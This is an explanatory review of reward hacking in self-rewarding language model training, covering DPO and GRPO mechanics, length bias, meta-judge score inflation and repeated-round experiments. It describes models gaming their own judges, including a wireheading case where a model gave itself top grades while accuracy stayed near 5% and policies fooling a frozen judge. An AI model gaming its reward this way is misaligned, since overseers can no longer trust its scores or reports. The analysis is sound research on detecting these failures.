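# Reward hacking when a language model is trained on its own judgements

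## How self-rewarding training works and how it can go wrong

In its first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to continue text. Developers then train it to give useful answers, usually with the help of human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to write answers that the second model scores highly. In self-rewarding training, the language model scores its own answers and trains on those scores, which removes the need for most of the human judgements.

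The model under training is called the policy. The judge scores the policy's answers, and may be another model or the same model in a different role. These scores are used as the reward, the number that training pushes up. Reward hacking is a rise in the reward without a matching rise in the quality it is meant to measure. The problem is older than language models. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) cites a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it looked as if it had grasped the object.

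In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let a model grade itself because human preference data are limited in amount and quality, and because a fixed scoring model cannot improve as the policy does. They noted that they had not established whether reward hacking could occur in their set-up.

### One round of the loop

Before starting the self-rewarding loop, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers from a public dataset called Open Assistant and 1,630 examples of grading. A version of the model wrote those gradings, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had. The human ranking is an outside anchor, meaning information the model did not produce. After this stage, the training pairs depended on the model's own scores, although the team used another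 company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop each training run.

A round then begins with a new prompt, which a fixed model (Llama 2-Chat 70B) writes. The policy samples four answers to it. The same model next receives each answer inside a grading prompt with five additive points:

1. The answer is relevant and gives some information.
2. It addresses a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements in a useful way.
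4. It is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, direct and well organised.
5. It is impeccably tailored to the user and reflects expert knowledge.

The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then a total score. The same model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of answer pairs when given the additive prompt, but on only 26.6% when given a prompt that described five quality levels to choose from.

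The model's scores vary between samples, so it grades each answer three times and the researchers average the results. They pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and discard the prompt if the two tie. They then train the model on these pairs, and the resulting model writes and grades the answers in the next round. Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds of training, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second.

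### How scores become training

The training step is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised as a way to learn from preferences without first fitting a scoring model. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the policy trains to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)\right], \qquad d(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

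The quantity $d(y)$ measures how much more likely the policy makes an answer than a reference model does. Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed model, normally a copy of the policy from before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference (Yuan and colleagues used 0.1). The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference. Keeping the policy close to the reference keeps its answers near the kind of text on which the scores are still accurate.

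The judge's scores determine which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, but they don't appear in the formula. A pair with scores of 4.3 and 4.1 therefore trains the policy in the same way as a pair with scores of 5 and 1.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does use the scores. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, they receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets an advantage:

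$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The mean is the group's average reward and std is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If a judge becomes one point more generous to every answer, the reward curve rises but the advantages stay the same, so the change has no effect on what the policy learns. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences. A group with scores of 4.6, 4.6, 4.6 and 4.7 produces the same advantages as one with 1, 1, 1 and 5, so a tiny bias among near-equal answers can affect training as much as a large difference in scores.

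This example uses invented numbers to show how a small bias in the judge can make training go wrong. Suppose four answers have the true qualities below, and the judge scores them accurately except that it adds 0.2 points for every hundred words.

| Answer | Words | True quality | Judge's score | Advantage from true quality | Advantage from judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
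| B | 300 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| C | 150 | 3.0 | 3.3 | −0.42 | −0.54 |
| D | 200 | 2.4 | 2.8 | −1.43 | −1.36 |

Because this judge is biased toward length, it pairs B with D instead of A with D, so the chosen answer is the longer of the pair rather than the shorter. DPO therefore doesn't train on A, the best of the four answers, while GRPO still uses A but gives it less credit than B. If the policy then adds a hundred words to every answer without changing the quality, its average score rises by 0.2. Averaging three gradings does not help, because averaging removes noise and this error is the same every time.

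*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta, includes a direct remedy for length bias. It treats all scores near the top as equal and chooses the shortest answer among them, then rejects the longest answer among those near the bottom. If "near" means within a fifth of the range between the highest and lowest scores, the pair in the example goes back to A over D. The researchers could correct for length because they knew about that bias, but this approach can't correct a bias that nobody has noticed.

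### Three routes to a higher score

In the example, the judge never changed. The whole gain came from answers moving toward something the judge overrates, which can happen with any judge that makes systematic errors.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, isolated the effect. Qwen3 models answered grade-school maths problems in a format that suppresses reasoning and so keeps accuracy low. They judged their own answers without seeing the correct ones, and were trained with DPO to prefer the answers they had accepted. Zhou then used the judge as it was before training to measure the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 after one round, although the number of wrong answers barely changed. The accepted errors were tidy but had wrong arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than before,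 so a length correction would not have caught them. Zhou's overall measure of the damage is the judge–truth gap, the share of answers accepted minus the share correct.

Training can also go wrong when the model trains on the grades it writes. In Africa and Ting's experiment, a model writes an answer and then a grade for it, and the grade is the reward. The update covers the text of both, so a high grade makes the model more likely to write high grades, regardless of the answer's quality. With Llama-3.1-8B on one-sentence news summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Africa and Ting call this wireheading, a kind of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement. They argue on theoretical grounds that the best policy for that reward is to award itself top marks every time, because top marks are always available and honest work earns less on average.

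The basic loop of Yuan and colleagues uses the grading text only to sort the answers. The DPO pairs contain just prompts and answers, so training never directly rewards the model for grading generously.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* is an intermediate case because it does train the grading text. In a third role, as meta-judge, the same model compares two of its own gradings of one answer and picks the one it judges more accurate. DPO then uses the better-rated gradings as chosen examples and the worse-rated ones as rejected examples. Although the instructions don't favour high scores, by the second iteration the meta-judge preferred the higher of two differing scores 97.68% of the time. The judge's average score for answers from the original, untrained model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7, which is score inflation in the strict sense because the quality of those answers hadn't changed.

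The remaining way this training can go wrong is that the judge drifts. When the judge shares the policy's weights, every update to the policy also changes the judge, even if the training data contains no grading text. The change can make its grading better or worse. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, the judge's agreement with human rankings rose slightly, though the loop had added no new grading examples. It could just as well fall, for instance if the judge becomes more tolerant of whatever the policy has recently started doing. Under the GRPO formula, a uniform shift in scores does not harm the policy, but a shift that changes the order of answers does.

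Re-grading answers can separate these effects. If an unchanged judge scores new answers higher but their quality has not improved, the model is exploiting the judge's errors. If the updated judge scores old answers higher than the original judge did, the scores have inflated. Whether training on grades or drift caused the inflation depends on whether the training data included grading text.

### Whose weights the judge uses

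A live judge has the policy's current weights. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) used one to train Qwen3-32B on medical conversations with GRPO. The policy grades its own answers against physician-annotated rubrics, with about eleven criteria per conversation, so the judge changes with every training step. Ye and colleagues call it "a moving target" and warn against comparing its training rewards with those from another grader. They chose this design partly to save time, because scoring with a separately hosted grader took 70–80% of each step. Yuan and colleagues' judge is also live, but it changes only between rounds, because the model grades the whole batch before DPO begins.

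A frozen judge keeps the same weights throughout training. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as self-judging, but its judge is a frozen copy of Qwen 2.5 7B that sees only the text inside the answer tags. The word "self" in a title therefore doesn't reliably show whether the judge is updated along with the policy. On an arithmetic puzzle, the policy found ways to fool this judge under three of the four grading prompts the team tried, even though it was frozen.

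A separate judge has its own weights, which may stay frozen or train alongside the policy. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge alongside the policy. One model sets tasks, another solves them, and an 8-billion-parameter scoring model judges the answers. The judge trains on pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. The solver's answer ranks above the task-setter's, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one written in a single attempt. These rankings rest on assumptions about which answer is usually better and can be wrong for a given pair, but they do not depend on the judge's own scores.

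They argue for updating the judge because a frozen one limits how far the policy can improve. Once the policy satisfies every distinction the judge can make, the scores carry no more information. Simonds and colleagues suspected this was why their policy's progress levelled off. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that keeps retraining the scoring model, because an old one may no longer be good enough for a changed policy.

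| Judge | Answers exploit its errors | Grades trained upward | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Possible | Only if grading text enters the update | Possible |
| Frozen copy of the policy | Possible | No | No |
| Separate, frozen | Possible | No | No |
| Separate, updated | Possible | Depends on the judge's training data | Depends on the judge's training data |

Keeping the judge's weights fixed and separate from the policy's rules out two of the routes to reward hacking by construction. The policy can still exploit the judge's errors in every row of the table, and how much it does so depends on how many errors the judge makes and how easily the policy finds them during training.

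### What papers mean by "collapse"

Papers on self-rewarding use the word "collapse" for several different events, some of them much worse than others.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports a fall in accuracy under a reward that involves no written judgement. The model answers a maths problem 32 times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. On one training set, accuracy on unseen problems at first rose about as fast as it did when the reward was based on true answers. It peaked at around 400 to 600 steps, then fell just as the self-assigned reward jumped. After the fall, the model produced near-random text followed by the same template answer, almost regardless of the question. This is an optimal solution for a reward that only measures agreement, because identical answers always match the most common one.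 The same failure is much less likely with a judge that reads the question, since the judge would have to accept that answer every time.

Giving the same answer to every question is different from settling on one answer for each question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a proposition about the second, which it calls "model collapse". It states that with majority voting as the reward, the policy's most likely answer to a question tends toward probability 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. The policy's answers to a question then stop varying, but they can still be right if its most likely answer was right before training.

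Scores can also get stuck at the top of the scale. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, scores moved closer to the maximum of five points, which made further improvement hard to detect. This is a failure of the scale, and the answers may be fine. Nor does saturation prove reward hacking. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) mark the point at which average reward reaches 99% of its highest value in a run, and they find one even when the reward comes from correct answers. Good runs differed from bad ones in how long they took to reach that point, with slower runs doing better on new problems.

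*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "collapse" to mean that the two answers in a pair become too alike. As the team repeated the basic loop with Llama3.1-8B, the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by an outside model (GPT-4o-mini), shrank ninefold. The model's internal representations of the two answers also converged. The DPO update is a pull toward the chosen answer minus a pull toward the rejected one. Wang and colleagues prove that its size is at most a constant times the distance between those representations, so the update goes to zero as the distance does. The model then stops learning and stays roughly as good as it was, whereas the one that Shafayat and colleagues trained kept changing and lost much of what it had gained.

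## Judge scores and answer length in the first self-rewarding runs

Researchers at Meta and partner universities ran the first two tests of self-rewarding training in 2024, on models that are now several generations old. Both tests showed gains, but each also produced a warning sign. In the first, the win rate doubled while the answers more than doubled in length. In the second, the judge began to give higher scores to answers that had not changed. These signs make it harder to tell how much of the gains came from better answers, though they don't prove that the gains were false.

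### Three models in sequence

Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 2 70B. They trained the first, M1, only on the human-written answers and the grading examples. They then trained M1 with one round of DPO on pairs of answers it had generated and scored, which produced M2, and trained M2 in the same way to produce M3. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 everyday instructions. GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each instruction with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rate is roughly the share of comparisons the model wins.

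| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Judge's pairwise agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench, conversations graded by GPT-4 (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| Natural Questions, factual recall | 35.48% | 33.07% | 31.86% |
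| MMLU, exam questions | 69.34% | 69.31% | 69.37% |

Grading examples filtered by human rankings first raised the judge's agreement with people by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds that followed raised it by another three points. The test used human-written answers, so it didn't measure whether the judge had begun to overrate the long answers that the policy was now producing, whose scores mattered for training.

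The last three tests in the table are graded with answer keys, not by GPT-4. Scores fell on two of them and stayed flat on the third. The drops are small, and Yuan and colleagues noted that their training prompts had little to do with such tests. Still, the results give no evidence that the model gained knowledge or reasoned better. The researchers thought training mainly helped it use knowledge it already had, since win rates rose in most categories of instruction but not in mathematics and logical reasoning.

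Three of the paper's authors also checked GPT-4's verdicts against their own. For 50 instructions, they compared each model's answer with one from a baseline trained only on the human-written answers, without knowing which was which, and took the majority verdict. The later models won by larger margins, as they did in GPT-4's verdicts. This is useful evidence, but the sample is small, the raters had a stake in the result, and people also tend to prefer longer answers.

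Yuan and colleagues also tried training without rejected answers. They added 11,254 answers that the model had given a perfect score of five to ordinary supervised training. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. Imitating its own top-rated answers produced no measurable improvement, so the gain in the successful runs depended on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answers are usually longer, length is part of that contrast.

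The paper listed the growth in length and the open question of reward hacking among its limitations. It also acknowledged that a language model supplied both the training reward and much of the final evaluation.

### How much of the gain length could explain

AlpacaEval's original win rate is easy to raise, without any training, by having a model write longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing only the instruction that came with each prompt. When they asked Claude 2.1 to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate rose from 15.7% to 24.4%. The win rate of an older version of GPT-4 (0613) rose from 15.8% to 23.2%.

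Those figures allow a rough estimate for Llama 2 70B. In that experiment, four models started with win rates between 9% and 19%, and asking them for detail multiplied those rates by 1.34 to 1.55. The same factors would raise M1's win rate from 9.94% to between 13% and 15%, an increase equal to a third to a half of the gain that Yuan and colleagues reported. But their models' answers grew 2.3-fold, and an instruction to add detail may lengthen answers by less than that. The four models' win rates were 1.7 to 2.7 times as high when they were asked for detail as when they were asked for brevity, a range that includes M3's twofold rise. So length could account for anything from about a third of the gain to all of it.

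Some of the extra length may have been useful, because a longer answer can contain more information, but much of it seems unnecessary given the instructions. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how long the answer to each of the 805 instructions should be, and for 63% of them the estimate was three sentences or fewer. M3's answers averaged 2,552 characters, or around 400 words. The GPT-4 Turbo answers they were compared with were also long, averaging 2,049 characters, but M3's had become longer.

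Dubois and colleagues proposed a correction, which later studies of self-rewarding use. They fit a model of GPT-4's choices that separates the effect of length from the rest:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta \ell}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the tested model's general strength against GPT-4 Turbo, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The term $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\psi$ is how much that difficulty affects the tested model. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and tanh makes each extra word matter less as the length difference grows. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would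 win if both answers were equally long. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a large public vote on chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The length correction doesn't remove the effect of length entirely. GPT-4 Turbo's controlled win rate rose from 41.9% with an instruction to be brief to 51.6% with an instruction to be detailed, compared with a rise from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a model whose controlled rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. A difference of a few points between two controlled rates can therefore still result from a difference in length. Yuan and colleagues published before the correction existed and gave no controlled figures.

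### Training the judge with a meta-judge

In July 2024, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* addressed a different weakness of the basic loop, which trains the model to answer but never directly to judge. The paper argued that if judging does not improve, the policy will either stop improving or overfit the reward. In its method, the model also judges its own judgements and trains on the results.

The team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and first trained it on the grading examples from the earlier study. Each of four rounds then used 5,000 prompts and went as follows:

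1. The policy writes seven answers to each prompt.
2. The same model, as judge, grades every answer 11 times on the five-point scale. The average of the valid grades is the answer's score, and these scores determine the chosen and rejected answers.
3. For each prompt, the procedure selects the answer whose grades vary the most, because that is where the judge is least certain.
4. The model, now as meta-judge, reads the gradings of that answer two at a time and picks the more accurate one. It sees each pair in both orders, so 11 gradings can require up to 110 comparisons.
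5. The results become an Elo score for each grading. Elo is the rating system used in chess, in which a player's rating depends on whom they beat.
6. The grading with the highest Elo score becomes the chosen example and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected example. The meta-judge favours wordy gradings, so the team discarded pairs whose chosen grading was too long.
7. DPO trains the model on the answer pairs and the grading pairs together.

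The Elo step finds the ratings $\varepsilon$ that best fit the observed wins, assuming that grading $m$ beats grading $n$ with probability $\sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$. Before fitting, the team reweighted the wins to offset any preference for the grading shown first. If gradings shown first had won 60% of the time, a win by the grading shown first would count as 0.4 and a win by the one shown second as 0.6.

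Judge training ran only in the first two rounds. Rounds three and four used answer pairs alone.

### Rising scores for unchanged answers

The meta-judge picked the higher of two scores 63.04% of the time in the first round and 97.68% in the second.

A plausible mechanism is that DPO made generous grading more likely, because the 63 to 37 tilt left the chosen gradings more generous on average than the rejected ones. The meta-judge has the same weights as the judge, so it would change too, even though its own verdicts never enter the training data. After one round of training, the meta-judge favoured the more generous grading almost every time.

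The meta-judge picked the higher score almost every time, so its choices depended little on the rest of the grading. Preferring higher scores could have been correct if the judge had been too strict, but the judge was not obviously strict, since its average score was already 4.1 out of 5.

The team measured the resulting score inflation, from 4.1 to above 4.7, on a fixed set of validation prompts. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each prompt, and the judge from each stage graded those same answers, so the increase does not measure whether the policy's new answers were better or worse.

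The shift need not have damaged training by itself, since DPO uses only the order of the scores. The reduced room at the top of the scale matters more. An average of 4.1 leaves 0.9 points for better answers, while one above 4.7 leaves less than 0.3, and smaller score gaps make it harder to find usable pairs. The judge also began to give scores of 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the instructions called for whole points. These finer scores partly offset the problem because they helped to separate good answers from slightly better ones.

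Position bias grew as well. The grading shown first won 43.92% of comparisons in the first round and 68.11% in the second. When both gradings gave the same score, that figure rose from 47.79% to 87.75%, so by the second round order nearly determined the winner in these cases. Reweighting the wins can remove the average advantage of being shown first, but it can't recover a judgement of quality that the meta-judge never made. The team blamed this bias for the lack of further improvement in the third round.

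*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, repeats both complaints and adds that the gains level off over the rounds. This is truer of the judge than of the policy, whose length-controlled win rate rose by four points in the last round.

### Holding the length down

The same study's length control chooses the shortest answer in a band of top scores and rejects the longest in a band of bottom scores. One parameter, $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets the width of both bands. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the top band starts at $(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}$ and the bottom band ends at $(1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}$.

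If the scores run from 3 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the top band covers 4.2 to 5 and the bottom band covers 3 to 3.8. When $\rho$ is 0, the rule takes only the highest and lowest scores, as in the original loop.

The team varied $\rho$ in the fourth round of a comparison run, which used self-rewarding without a meta-judge:

| Setting in round four | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length |
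|---|---|---|---|
| Before round four | 34.87% | 34.59% | 1,967 |
| $\rho = 0$ | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| $\rho = 0.3$ | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |
| Discard chosen answers over 2,500 characters | 32.90% | 33.33% | 1,982 |

In the row for $\rho = 0$, the uncorrected win rate rose by a point and a half while the length-controlled rate fell slightly, so on that evidence the round only made answers longer. This shows, on a small scale, the problem with the earlier study's headline figure. Stronger length control moved the two measures in opposite directions. Discarding long chosen answers, a cruder remedy, lowered both.

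The control had a fairly weak drift to counter, though. Without it, the fourth round lengthened answers by about 5% in the comparison run and 7% in the meta-rewarding run, compared with 42% and 64% in the two rounds of the earlier study. The comparison run also used $\rho = 0$ in its first three rounds, with only a length filter in the first, and its average answer length barely changed. One likely reason is that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers started at about 1,900 characters, close to the length of GPT-4 Turbo's, whereas M1's had started at half that.

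The meta-rewarding run needed stronger length control in later rounds. The team set $\rho$ to 0 in the first round, 0.32 in the second and third, and 0.4 in the fourth. In the fourth round, the average answer would have been 2,127 characters long with $\rho = 0.3$, compared with 2,003 with $\rho = 0.4$. The length stayed flat because people monitored it and adjusted $\rho$, using information the model did not supply.

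### What improved despite the inflation

The policy's results improved with length held roughly constant. The next table compares the original model, the same model after training on the grading examples, and the model from the fourth round of each run.

| | Original | After grading examples | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 22.92% | 25.47% | 35.49% | 39.44% |
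| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 20.6% | 24.2% | 27.3% | 29.1% |
| Judge agrees with GPT-4, pairs the judge picked | 55.80% | 61.66% | 64.44% | 64.50% |
| Judge agrees with GPT-4, fixed pairs | 55.95% | 51.48% | 52.97% | 57.44% |
| Judge agrees with human rankings | 62.81% | 63.20% | 61.48% | 62.96% |

The 16.5-point rise in the controlled win rate is hard to attribute to length, because answers grew by only about 100 characters. Without the meta-judge, the grading examples contributed 2.5 points and ordinary self-rewarding another ten, so judge training accounts for at most the last four. Its advantage on Arena-Hard was 1.8 points, within the margin of error of about two points either way. The comparison is also slightly confounded, because the meta-rewarding run used stronger length control from the second round on. Raising $\rho$ to 0.3 in the other run's fourth round closed little of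 the gap, but nobody reran the earlier rounds.

The evidence that the judge itself improved is weaker. For the third row of the table, each judge ranked seven answers from the original model, and the team asked GPT-4 whether the top answer was better than the bottom one. The meta-rewarding judge led clearly in the early rounds, by as much as 12 points in round two when ties are left out. By round four, the judge without meta-judge training had caught up. On the 170 fixed pairs, where GPT-4 had picked a clear winner in advance, the final judge scored 1.5 points higher than the original model, a difference of two or three pairs.

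The judge's agreement with human rankings of human-written answers peaked at 66.64% in the second round, then fell back to its starting level. The researchers suspected that the model's own answers had by then moved too far from human-written ones, and acknowledged that the judge had improved little at rating answers it had not generated. Training depends on the model's own answers, but the only check on those came from GPT-4, which also graded the benchmarks. Any preference GPT-4 shares with the judge therefore counts as an improvement in both the check and the benchmarks.

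*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reported the same headline figures when it appeared at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in 2025. Its abstract still described the results as strong evidence that models can improve themselves without human supervision. That claim fits poorly with the method, which used grading examples filtered by human rankings and a length control set by hand.

### Later runs of the same loop

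Three groups repeated the basic loop in 2025 and got conflicting results. All three used it as a baseline for their own methods, which gave them some incentive to find that it performed poorly.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest case of longer answers being mistaken for better ones. In the first of three training rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct, both the uncorrected and length-controlled win rates improved, the latter from 23.52% to 26.74%. Over the next two rounds, the answers grew by half, from 1,916 to 2,871 characters. The uncorrected win rate rose by another two points, while the length-controlled rate lost nearly all it had gained. Zhou and colleagues call this a possible "false improvement". Anyone using only the uncorrected win rate, the only one available in early 2024, would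 have concluded that all three rounds were successful.

Wang and colleagues got a much better result from Llama-3.1-8B. Answers lengthened by 42% over four rounds, but the length-controlled win rate more than doubled, from 8.73% to 19.92%, and most of the gain remained after the correction. Scores on tests with answer keys also rose slightly, with GSM8K going from 53.0% to 55.0%.

This self-rewarding run also relied on GPT-4o, which generated the grading examples used to teach the model to judge. The team kept the examples that matched existing rankings. GPT-4o then evaluated the model on the benchmarks, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to write answers that GPT-4o rates highly. A length correction would not remove this effect.

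Both groups also tried Mistral-7B without prior instruction tuning. The controlled rate rose from 12.72% to 25.48% in Wang and colleagues' runs, but only from 10.65% to 10.74% in Zhou and colleagues' runs. The quality of the judge may well explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues' Mistral judge picked the better answer only about half the time on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, which is no better than random guessing, so its pairs contain almost no information about quality. The groups also used different prompts and different numbers of answers per prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judge quality.

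In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran self-rewarding and meta-rewarding on Qwen3-8B without any human-written answers or grading examples. On AlpacaEval, self-rewarding slightly lowered the length-controlled win rate and meta-rewarding raised it by about two points, while the average length stayed near 3,100 characters in both. Qwen3-8B already wrote long answers and beat GPT-4 Turbo more often than not, so it had less to gain from better or longer answers. On other tasks, the average story length rose from 1,369 to 1,887 under self-rewarding and 2,189 under meta-rewarding, and summaries became shorter under self-rewarding and longer under meta-rewarding.

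| Self-rewarding run | Model | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 1,092 → 2,552 | 9.94 → 20.44% | – |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, comparison run | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,943 → 2,005 | 25.10 → 35.37% | 25.47 → 35.49% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,549 → 2,871 | 16.14 → 28.44% | 23.52 → 24.01% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 965 → 1,192 | 6.35 → 7.22% | 10.65 → 10.74% |
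| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,324 → 1,882 | 5.96 → 19.69% | 8.73 → 19.92% |
| Ou and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 3,100 → 3,074 | 55.07 → 53.69% | 52.37 → 51.29% |

The studies used different evaluators, so the figures are comparable within a row but only loosely between rows. Even so, growth in length is a poor predictor of whether a run worked. The Mistral-7B-Instruct run gained half a point on the controlled measure while its answers grew by 85%. The Llama-3.1-8B run gained eleven points with 42% growth, and the Llama-3-8B-Instruct run gained ten points with only 3%.

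### Why answers get longer

The obvious cause of the growth in length is a judge that prefers long answers, and Ou and colleagues have direct evidence for it. In their method, the model compares its answers in pairs and trains on the results with a variant of GRPO. Their length control counts a comparison only when the two answers are within about 20% of each other in length, and gives more credit to a winner that is shorter than the loser. Summaries averaged around 600 tokens (word fragments) with this control, but passed 1,000 on average within a few iterations when the researchers removed it.

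DPO also pushes the model toward longer answers. The log-probability of an answer is a sum with one term per token, so a longer answer gives training more terms to change. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that, as a result, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model, $d(y)$ scaled by $\beta$, correlates only weakly with length on the original preference data but substantially on answers that the trained policy writes. A self-rewarding loop uses those answers to build the training data for the next round.

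*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) plotted the DPO loss for 1,000 random pairs and found that it was larger when the chosen answer was the longer one. Training therefore concentrated on the pairs that teach the model to write more, so answers could grow somewhat longer even if the judge had no preference for length.

Answers can also grow longer when the model doesn't judge itself. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an account of building a company's in-house model, reports that DPO increased average answer length from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens on a Russian-language benchmark. Switching to GRPO with a separate reward model made the problem worse, because the policy learned to ask itself extra questions and answer them. The developers had to add a length penalty and a stronger constraint to keep the policy close to the starting model.

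Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for three rounds with each of two judges. Answers grew by 24% when the model judged itself and by 37% when the judge was Skywork, a separate reward model trained on outside preference data. Skywork was still better at picking good answers, since the controlled win rate rose from 10.18% to 15.91% with it and stayed flat when the model judged itself.

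## Loss of usable preference pairs over repeated rounds

A self-rewarding loop can also stop working without score inflation. Each round needs pairs in which one answer is better and the judge can identify it. As the policy improves, its worst answers improve along with its best, and the judge has to rank answers that differ less and less. Scores clustered near the maximum, as in the meta-rewarding run, make this harder, but the problem would arise on any scale.

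Wang and colleagues, who measured the ninefold fall in the gap between chosen and rejected answers, attribute it to a loss of variety, because a model's answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other after preference training. The judge's noise doesn't shrink with the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error in each answer's averaged score has a standard deviation of 0.35 points. If one answer is really 1.5 points better than another, the judge ranks them correctly more than 99% of the time. If the difference is a ninth of that, the judge ranks them correctly only about 63% of the time, but DPO treats both labels as equally certain.

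GRPO has a similar problem when every answer in a group earns the same reward, because no answer then has an advantage and the prompt provides no training signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) reports that 443 prompts had newly reached this state by step 80 of a training run. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 22% to 33% over the same steps, so prompts can lose contrast because the model has learned to solve them. When the model judges its own answers, uniformly top rewards are harder to interpret because it may also be accepting wrong answers.

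### What the gradient bound proves

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair, which determines how training changes the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad \hat r = \beta\,[\,d(y_w)-d(y_l)\,]$$

The factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ shrinks as the policy comes to favour the chosen answer. The square bracket gives the direction of the update, and Wang and colleagues bound its size:

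$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers, and $C$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes along the straight line between them. The bound follows from the mean value theorem, because a gradient that changes no faster than $C$ can't differ much between two nearby points. Two paraphrases therefore produce nearly equal gradients, which almost cancel.

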